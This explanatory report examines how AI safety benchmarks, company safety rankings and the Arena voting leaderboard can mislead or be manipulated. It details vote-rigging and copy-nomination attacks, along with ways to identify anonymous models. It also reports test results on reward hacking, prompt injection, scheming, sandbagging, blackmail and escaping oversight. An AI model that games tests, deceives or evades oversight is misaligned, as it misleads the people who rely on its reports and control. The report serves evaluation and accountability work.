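A smaller experiment shows how evaluators can check for memorised safety prompts without a hidden set. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes writing 200 new versions of a published prompt that tempts a model into insider trading, then giving each version to each model 100 times. A model that refused the published wording but accepted the new versions would probably have memorised the test without learning the rule. The post *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* gives results from what appears to be the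 same experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. The older Llama 2 broke the rule more often when the prompt was longer, but its results on the published prompt were similar to those on others of the same approximate length. Neither model showed signs of having memorised the answer.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can safeguard a model by training it to refuse, adding instructions, and installing separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A safety score usually measures the combined effect. AILuminate tested some systems through the developers' own interfaces, where developers can add safeguards, as Ghosh and colleagues point out. An open-weight model tested without its recommended filters may look worse than a closed rival even if the underlying models behave alike.

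*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, to show whether the safeguards work and how much harm the model could do if someone removed or bypassed them. A model that gives no dangerous help may have strong safeguards, or it may lack the knowledge to help, in which case its safeguards could fail in a more capable successor.

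The researchers at FAR.AI illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
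|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

On the second test alone, o1 looks about as safe as Claude and Gemini. The first test shows that o1 can give an attacker more useful information, so more depends on its safeguards. On the first test alone, o1 looks the same as GPT-4o, which fulfilled half of the dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues call this an illustration, not a formal safety assessment, and these models are now old.

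At the time, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported tests of versions that rarely refuse, and Google had reported only tests with safeguards. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. A ranking based on these documents would have compared results from different test conditions. Publishing both results would also make it harder to present a new filter as a safer model, because the filter would not change the score without safeguards.

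Because detailed scores for dangerous abilities may be sensitive, Bowen and colleagues ask companies to say at least whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test the version without safeguards under strict security, so the public does not have to rely on the company's own figures.

### What benchmark authors say about publicity

In interviews that Li and colleagues held between November 2025 and January 2026, two creators of safety benchmarks expressed doubts about how companies use them. One saw the benchmarks as part of companies' publicity and said a good score mainly lets a company say "my product is okay". The other hoped the benchmarks would hold developers to account, but worried that the scores give developers "a false sense" of safety because she had often found the benchmarks themselves lacking. Neither described a specific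 case of a company misusing a score, so their remarks are informed opinion, not evidence of gaming.

Several participants did not know whether anyone was using their benchmarks. One had put his online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether developers had adopted it, so he saw no reason to keep it up to date. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. He was the participant who had criticised its use in publicity. He assumes that any prompt he publishes will soon end up in the training data of new models, so he gives each set of prompts an estimated expiry date.

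## Company safety rankings: the AI Safety Index, Gray Swan and Arena

Safety benchmarks are also used to rank whole companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI developers in July 2026, partly on their models' results in outside safety benchmarks. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how safely models behave as agents. Arena ranks models by public votes and does business with the developers it ranks. The three organisers depend on the ranked companies in different ways.

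| Ranking | What the ranked companies supply | Interests and ties of the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Public documents and answers to a survey | The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it campaigns on AI risk itself |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models; Nvidia also helped to build 12 of the 17 benchmarks | AI developers use Gray Swan's platform, and its co-founder sits on OpenAI's board |
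| Arena | Models, including unreleased ones | Arena sells evaluations to developers |

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders. Current Harms combines safety benchmark results with indicators on privacy, serious incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks covers the rules a company has published for managing severe risks, and Existential Safety covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Governance and Accountability includes protection for whistleblowers, and the sixth domain is Information Sharing.

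The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven reviewers the same day. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Reviewers graded the domains close to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

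The grades follow the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and a D- 0.7. In the published results, each company gets the highest grade its score reaches, so Anthropic's 2.66, just short of a B- (2.7), counts as a C+.

| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
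| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have kept OpenAI at C+ by giving it a B there instead of a C, which would have added 1/5 of a point to the domain score and 1/30 to the total. A one-step change between editions may therefore depend on one reviewer's judgment, and outsiders cannot check how far the reviewers disagreed.

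Grades also depend on the cut-off date. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, too late to affect the company's grade. A new edition appears about twice a year, so companies can try to publish favourable documents in time for the next one.

### Whether answering the survey raises a grade

The institute emailed 35 questions to the companies on 20 April. Sixteen cover whistleblowing policies, and most of the others cover outside testing, internal use of new models and safety practices. The five companies that answered took the first five places. This pattern alone doesn't show that answering helped them, because a company that does more safety work also has more to report.

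Answering the survey can raise a grade directly, however, since it is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. Reviewers set their own weights, so the exact effect is unknown. If they weighted all ten indicators equally and answering turned a zero into an A (4.0), the domain score would rise by 4.0/10 = 0.4 and the overall score, averaged across six domains, by 0.4/6, or about 0.07. That would have lifted xAI, which had answered the previous survey but not this one, from 0.65 (F) to 0.72 (D-).

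The missing answers explain little of xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. Its D in the winter edition means a score of at least 1.0, assuming the same grade boundaries, so it lost at least 0.35 points. Not answering would directly account for less than a fifth of that loss. The answers might also have helped xAI in other domains, but the reviewers had more serious complaints. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they found that no procedure linked a dangerous test result to a release decision.

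Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies with almost equal scores, both got a D for Information Sharing, although only Z.ai answered the survey. In Governance and Accountability, which includes the whistleblowing questions, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba a D-. The companies differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test, but it shows that answering the survey doesn't guarantee a better grade.

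### Whether publishing more documents raises a grade

The Future of Life Institute tells companies on its website how they can "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". It advises several of them to publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Such a document may reflect real changes in the company or describe rules that nobody follows. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

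Public commitments count most directly in the Information Sharing domain, where five of the ten indicators concern voluntary steps such as signing a code or answering the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best scores in this domain and their worst in Existential Safety.

Still, a single document can't raise the score of a company near the bottom by much. Mistral got an F for Safety Frameworks, and the index advises it to publish a full framework. If doing so raised Mistral's score in that domain from zero to Meta's C-, which means a score below 2.0, its total would rise by less than 2.0/6, to no more than 0.66, and Mistral would still fail.

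Reviewers can also mark a company down when its conduct contradicts its documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the index criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from speaking badly of it. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause development. Reviewers can penalise only conduct that becomes public, so the institute relies on investigative journalists as well as company documents.

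A change in a company's rank may reveal little about how much the company has improved. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place as its grade improved from D to D+, and the index credits it with a more detailed safety framework. But both of the companies it overtook received lower grades than in the winter. Meta's winter score must have been at least 1.0, which would also have put it fourth this time.

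A company can also influence its Current Harms grade through benchmark scores, because four of the domain's nine indicators are results from outside benchmarks or collections of benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety. A developer that trains its model on the test prompts, or trains it to refuse too much, may therefore raise both the model's score and the company's grade. Alibaba's models did better on these benchmarks than expected, and the company got its best grade, a C-, in this domain, though nothing suggests that it gamed the tests.

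### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute both grades companies and campaigns on AI policy. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Some reviewers are campaigners too. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur heads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The index faults Mistral because the company's leaders play down extreme risks. A company that shares Mistral's view could reasonably object that part of the ranking measures agreement with the institute's views.

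Ranking the companies again without Existential Safety gives a rough test of this objection. OpenAI averages 2.28 across the six domains, so its domain scores total 13.68. Its D+ in Existential Safety stands for a score from 1.3 to just under 1.7, which puts its average in the other five domains between 2.40 and 2.48. By the same calculation, Anthropic's average is between 2.85 and 2.93, and Google DeepMind's between 2.15 and 2.21. Leaving out the domain raises the leaders' scores, but the order of all nine companies stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might change places. This calculation cannot show how the institute's views affected the other indicators, which it also chose.

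Companies dispute some of the evidence, especially on military use, which is new in this edition of the index. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its AI and a US strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use broke none of the company's rules because a human made the final decision.

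### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan ranks models by how they behave in tests, so a company cannot improve its rank by publishing a policy. Its tracker has 17 benchmarks, on topics including reward hacking, manipulative design and ideological bias. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests, and that Gray Swan wants to collect independent results in one place.

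The reward-hacking test gives each model 25 scenarios. In the prompt-injection test, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model has to read, and the tracker reports how often an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. Lower rates are better in the table, which combines iAfrica's figures with one for Kimi from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Test | Model | Developer | Failure rate |
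|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
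| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on reward hacking, but the order among the leaders is uncertain. The test has 25 scenarios, so each accounts for four percentage points. Astra and the two Claude models are 3.3 points apart, so adding or removing one scenario could reverse their order. The gap between Astra and Grok equals more than 12 scenarios and is much harder to explain by the choice of scenarios.

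The prompt-injection figures depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attack had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

P(compromised) = 1 − (1 − p)^15

Nemotron's 94.3% would then correspond to about 17% for a single attempt, and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% to less than 0.2%. The models' ranking would not change, but a developer could make a weak model look much safer by quoting that rate.

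A developer can also choose which of the 17 results to advertise. One Google model has the best result on prompt injection, and another has one of the worst on reward hacking. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so its 62.8% does not show how the company's strongest models would do.

### Gray Swan's ties to the companies it ranks

Several of the ranked companies are also Gray Swan's customers or partners. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a contest, offered jointly with AI laboratories, with $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to make models misbehave. Its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* links to nine of Anthropic's safety reports and claims that Gray Swan's research informed their evaluations.

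Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Gray Swan. A company that helps to write a test can learn the test's methods before its rivals do, and can argue for including risks that its own models handle well. Nvidia and Microsoft also wrote a list of risk categories that Artificial Analysis now uses in its Safety Index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. That index tests models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which makes it harder to score well by refusing everything.

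Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, though it does not favour any particular developer. The company sells software that monitors AI systems and blocks attacks on them, and results showing that many models are vulnerable help advertise that software.

Gray Swan's closest personal tie is to OpenAI. OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to its board for his expertise in AI safety. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. A good result for OpenAI therefore reflects well on Kolter's committee, whether or not money changes hands.

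iAfrica reports Gray Swan's assurance that it pays for its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. This addresses the risk that a customer buys a better score or suppresses a bad one. It does not address Kolter's position, because he belongs to both organisations. An effective rule would keep him out of decisions about which tests to include, how to score them and when to publish the results.

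Apollo Research, another firm that tests models for AI developers, publishes some of its rules on conflicts of interest. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. This last rule covers shares more clearly than board seats. The Future of Life Institute covers more kinds of ties in its survey, where it asks companies to disclose an outside evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on them. Kolter's seat would count as a governance tie.

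### Paul Christiano's two roles

A similar question arose in September 2026 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. Paul Christiano, who had a post at CAISI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and Kolter's committee that month. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit.

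The OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes the CAISI post in the present tense, but Axios wrote in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he had "served" there. Axios also put him on the boards of both the non-profit and the company, whereas the Foundation specified that he would be only a non-voting observer at the company.

The usual safeguard for someone with two such roles is recusal from decisions that affect the other organisation. Keeping Christiano out of CAISI's work on OpenAI would deal with the obvious conflict but leave another, because a bad government test result for Anthropic or Google also benefits OpenAI. A complete recusal would have to cover tests of OpenAI's competitors and the standards that apply to all these companies.

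In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not discuss his government work. Board members can be critical of their company, but readers of a ranking cannot see how such views affect individual decisions.

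### Arena's income from developers

Arena sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks on its public leaderboard. Visitors cast the votes, so Arena cannot simply give a customer a higher score. But it decides how often each model appears and which votes to filter out, and its private testing can help a developer choose a version that voters like.

The leaderboard also affects other rankings. The Future of Life Institute used Arena's table of 11 April 2026 to help decide which companies to grade, and Arena gave the institute historical data. The institute also considered investment in new models and wanted at least one company from each of three continents. A place on Arena was not essential, since the institute kept DeepSeek, which had no model among the ten most capable at the time.

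Outsiders could look for favouritism by comparing how Arena treated developers' models before and after the developers became paying customers. If the models began to appear in more battles or lost fewer votes to filtering, and similar models from other developers showed no such change, payment would be a likely explanation. The comparison would require a list of customers, the dates of their contracts and the full voting records, but Arena publishes only a fraction of those records.

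### How to tell whether a tie has biased a ranking

Gray Swan ranked OpenAI first on reward hacking and Anthropic second. A Gray Swan co-founder sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic is a Gray Swan customer. These ties give Gray Swan a reason to favour the two companies, and favouritism could produce this order. But so could better training, perhaps helped by what the companies learned from Gray Swan's private tests.

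Other results make it unlikely that Gray Swan has a general policy of rewarding partners. Nvidia built most of the benchmarks with Gray Swan, yet its model did worst on prompt injection. Google did best, though it is not among the three platform users that Gray Swan names. These results cannot rule out a smaller advantage for one company on one test.

An independent laboratory could look for such an advantage by running the same model versions on the same scenarios and comparing its results with the published ones:

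bias = average (published rate − rerun rate) for companies with ties − the same average for companies without ties

If the second laboratory found failure rates three points higher for every company, the two averages would be equal and the bias would be zero. The three-point difference would then come from the test conditions. If only the companies with ties had higher rates in the rerun, the bias would be negative, meaning the published ranking had made them look too safe. The laboratory would need many more than 25 scenarios to detect an advantage of a few points, and its scorers should not know which company made each model.

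Rerunning the same scenarios would not reveal bias in how they were chosen. For Nvidia, a first check would be to compare its average rank on the tracker's 12 benchmarks from the partnership with its average rank on the other five. A much better rank on the 12 would suggest that helping to write the tests gave Nvidia an advantage, although those tests might also happen to suit its models. New scenarios on the same risks, written by people with no connection to Nvidia or Gray Swan, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

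## Vote manipulation that raises one model or lowers a rival

People with no influence over a voting leaderboard's organiser can still change its ranking. Anyone can vote on Arena, so a developer's employees and supporters could vote for its model or against a competitor's. Several research teams have shown in simulations that such votes can move models by many places. None of the teams identified a developer that had rigged votes.

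### How a vote affects models outside the battle

Arena calculates all its scores together, so each model's score depends on the scores of its opponents. Suppose model A has won 60% of its battles against model C. If someone casts false votes for C in battles against other models, C's score rises. A's record against C then counts for more, so A's score rises too, although A took no part in the new battles. A model that has rarely met C gains less and may fall behind A.

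Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this effect in a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes. Arena had over 190 models at the time, so any one of them appeared in only about 1% of battles, and an attacker who waited for the target model would waste most of their effort. Min and colleagues instead voted in every battle, each time casting the vote that most helped the target against the model ranked just above it. In one demonstration, this raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, while about 27,000 honest votes raised it by one. Smaller gains took only hundreds of false votes.

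### The cost of moving a model near the top

Researchers at Google and four universities worked with Arena's developers to estimate the cost of the simpler attack, in which attackers vote only when they recognise the target model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used past votes to simulate the attack, and the table gives some of its results.

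| Target model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1st to 5th | 1,315 | 82,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental (Google) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version (OpenAI) | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The number of prompts is the better measure of an attacker's effort, because most battles do not include the target model. At one prompt a minute, pushing the leader to second place would take about 580 hours, so an attacker would need software or many helpers.

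Models with few votes are usually easier to move up or down the leaderboard. ChatGPT-4o had 14,514 votes, while the May version of GPT-4o had 77,509 and needed more than five times as many false votes to fall one place. The number of false votes needed also depends on the gaps between neighbouring scores, but a recently added model is probably easier to move than one would expect from the leaderboard's total number of votes.

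### Strategic voting, nomination and prompting

*Leaderboard Hacking*, by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, compares three kinds of attack on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

- **Strategic voting** means voting dishonestly to help a target model. One version recalculates the ranking in every battle to find the most helpful vote. A cheaper version votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two answers.
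- **Strategic nomination** means submitting copies of another model that the target beats more easily than its competitors do.
- **Strategic prompting** means asking questions of a kind the target is good at and then voting honestly.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with recalculation | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Voting, by the simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
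| Nomination | Up to 10 copies of a model | 15 places |
| Prompting | Up to 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

The rise of 45 places was exceptional. Only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places under the combined attack, and nomination alone typically raised a model by one to seven places. The simple voting rule worked better than recalculation near the top of the ranking, lifting 15 models into the top five, while recalculation lifted eight. The models that rose furthest tended to start just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

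In test data of about 100,000 votes, raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The researchers found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so the same rise on Arena's text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes, could take up to 100,000. Arena's coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test data, so the same rise there should take fewer false votes than on the text leaderboard.

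Nomination also requires many battles. The average model in the set had roughly 3,700, and each copy in the simulation came with a full set of its own. Ten copies of an average model would add about 37,000 battles, more than a third of the original total. Ordinary visitors would cast those votes for free, but Arena would first have to accept the ten copies.

The prompting results probably include some luck. The researchers chose each model's best language from those with at least 20 battles, then added copies of existing battles in that language. If a model had won most of its 20 Hungarian battles by chance, the simulation would have repeated that luck thousands of times. Models whose best language had fewer battles did rise further, which fits this explanation. However, luck in rare languages can't be the whole explanation, because models also rose by up to 14 places when the researchers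 grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics.

### How a copy can change the order of two other models

*Leaderboard Hacking* explains these weaknesses by comparing Arena's method to a Borda count, an election rule known to be open to manipulation. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it.

For example, suppose seven voters rank three models. Five rank them B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, C, B. Someone then adds a slightly worse copy of C, which every voter ranks directly below C.

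| Model | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5×1 + 2×2 = 9 | 5×2 + 2×3 = 16 |
| B | 5×2 + 2×0 = 10 | 5×3 + 2×0 = 15 |
| C | 5×0 + 2×1 = 2 | 5×1 + 2×2 = 9 |
| Copy of C | – | 5×0 + 2×1 = 2 |

All seven voters rank A above the copy, so A gains seven points. Only five rank B above it, so B gains five. A therefore overtakes B, even though five of the seven still prefer B and no voter has changed their mind about either model.

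Arena differs from this example because its visitors compare two models at a time, and some pairs appear more often than others. The effect also depends on voters having different preferences. If they all had the same preferences and cast enough votes, adding a copy of C would not change the order of A and B.

Rankings can also shift without any manipulation, depending on which models are on the leaderboard. In the study's data, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the most battles, moved six other models up one to three places. For some models, the researchers found larger shifts than they could produce by removing the same number of battles at random.

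A developer can also submit copies of its own model and hope that one ranks higher by chance. Unlike Meta's private variants, all the copies appear on the leaderboard. If ten developers have equally good models, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, using Arena's scores from January 2026. One extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

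### Recognising anonymous models

Dishonest voting works only if the attacker can tell which model wrote an answer. The voting results in *Leaderboard Hacking* assume the attacker can do this. Nomination and prompting do not depend on that assumption.

The simplest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask its name. In tests by Google and its partners, asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family over 90% of the time. Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the name, so the researchers also trained simple classifiers on the words that models use. With well-chosen prompts, these recognised most target models with over 95% accuracy.

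That accuracy comes from a test in which half the answers were the target's. On Arena, the target might appear in only 1% of battles, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five battles without the target for every one with it. An attacker can reduce these errors by voting only when the detector is confident, but must submit more prompts to do so.

*Leaderboard Hacking* reports a harder test, in which the detector had to pick out a target model's answers to ordinary visitors' prompts. A quarter of the answers came from the target model. For most open-weight models, over 80% of the detector's most confident guesses were right, but for three OpenAI models only 40–50% were. The study's voting results are therefore less certain for closed commercial models, unless the attacker also chooses prompts that reveal which model is answering.

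Image models are easier to recognise. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them on 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis's image leaderboard. They gave each prompt to every model several times and used existing software to convert each picture into a list of numbers that captures its content and style. Then they averaged the lists for each model and attributed a new picture to the model with the closest average.

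This method identified the right model about 87% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It confused even two sizes of the same Stable Diffusion model in only about 3% of cases. When the researchers picked the most revealing prompts, accuracy rose to about 99%. Recognition is therefore harder, but still possible, when a leaderboard's operators write the prompts. The attacker has to generate pictures with all the candidate models, and accuracy levelled off at 10 to 15 pictures per model and prompt.

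### Changing first place by removing two votes

A ranking can also be fragile when nobody is attacking it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues from MIT and IBM looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then deleted those votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two changed the leader.

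The two leaders were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost one battle each to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two losses put it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* attributes the losses to the model that started in first place, but removing the leader's losses would have strengthened its lead. One passage in the paper also reverses the two models' starting ranks.

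An AI model used to check the two votes classified them as atypical. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested that voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention", according to The Decoder. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

These results measure a worst case. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards they tested, the leader stayed first in every trial.

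The researchers had the complete voting record and could pick the most damaging votes from it. An outsider cannot delete votes. To add one, an attacker has to wait for a useful pair of models, recognise them and get past Arena's checks, while honest visitors keep voting. The two votes therefore do not show that an outsider could take first place by casting two false ones.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared removing, reversing and adding votes. On the same 57,477 votes, its method changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Five is more than the two removals found earlier because both methods are approximate and can miss a smaller set. Nine added votes is very few, but the attacker would have to choose which models are compared as well as which one wins.

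The difference was much larger on Vision Arena, a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Removing 50 votes changed the leader, but the method found no way to change it by adding votes equal to as much as 5% of the data (nearly 1,500), though it may have missed one. Still, the number of votes that must be removed to change the leader is a poor estimate of how many false votes an attacker would need to add.

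### Checking voters

Arena learned of the two early rigging studies in August and September 2024, before they were published. It already limited how often people could vote and used bot protection and software to detect malicious users. While working with Google and the universities, it began to add login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. The researchers concluded that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. They also make voting less convenient, which may drive away some honest visitors.

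Arena can also check whether a person's votes almost always help the same model, as *Leaderboard Hacking* suggests, since honest votes should help some models and hurt others. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the votes over many people or by mixing false votes with honest ones. The paper also suggests that leaderboards stop people from viewing many battles without voting, because attackers skip battles that don't include their target. But honest visitors also skip battles when they have no opinion, and forcing them to choose would add noise.

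Voter checks do little against strategic prompting, since each vote is honest. A leaderboard could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that many questions in Hungarian would count no more than the usual few. The researchers propose this but have not tested it. With equal weights, a language with few votes would count as much as English, so a small number of false votes in that language could have a large effect.

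### Changing how votes become a ranking

To limit nomination, the researchers tested a harmonic version of the Borda count, which gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. At the best setting they found, the largest possible rise fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went from 2.74 places to 2.81. The method also reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models, even without an attack. With the harmonic weights at full strength, the average rise was 4.39 places, worse than with no defence.

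Hays and colleagues propose a different rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, to limit what a developer gains by submitting copies of its own model. Each developer ranks its models in advance, and no model may score higher than one its developer placed above it. If a developer submits two identical copies and the one it ranked first scores 1490 while the other scores 1510, the second copy's score drops to 1490. The developer cannot know beforehand which copy will score higher by chance, so the extra copy gives it almost no advantage. The rule would work even if Arena did not know that the two models were copies.

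The rule can hurt an honest developer that misjudges its own models or whose better model gets an unlucky score. A developer might also rank its models dishonestly to protect the one it cares about most. One variant of the rule therefore ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell the models apart. The proof that copying brings almost no advantage assumes that all voters have the same preferences, so it does not cover the Borda example above.

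Reporting ties is a simpler defense. Under a rule that LMArena used in 2025, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose margins of error lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. With this rule, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change which models held first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than their margins of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order of their scores.

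Allowing tied ranks often leaves Arena and developers with no clear winner to advertise. By March 2026 Arena no longer allowed ties, according to Hays and colleagues, although it now shows a range of possible places beside each rank. Margins of error also protect only against small disturbances. They shrink as votes accumulate, honest or not, so a large enough attack would make a false lead look certain.

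### Arena's evidence on actual attacks

In a note in the January 2025 paper with Google, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". Arena is in the best position to notice an attack, but it also has a reason to present its ranking as reliable, and an attack spread over many accounts might escape its checks. Outsiders would need the full voting record, with an anonymous code for each voter, to look for attacks themselves, but Arena releases only a fraction of its votes.

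## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August. The two companies had agreed to this cross-evaluation, but a developer can also test a rival's model without such an agreement and publish whatever it likes.

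OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason before answering. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. All six models are now old, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports appeared.

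Both companies tested the models through developer interfaces (APIs), not the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Each also relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests, so the results do not show how safe the finished products were. Anthropic could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not support that model.

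### What the two companies found

OpenAI tested whether models follow their operator's instructions, resist jailbreaks, invent facts, or scheme, such as by lying or deliberately underperforming. Anthropic mostly used long simulated conversations to check whether models would help with crimes, flatter users excessively, commit blackmail or try to escape oversight.

| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
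| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Obeying the operator when a user pushes back | OpenAI | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
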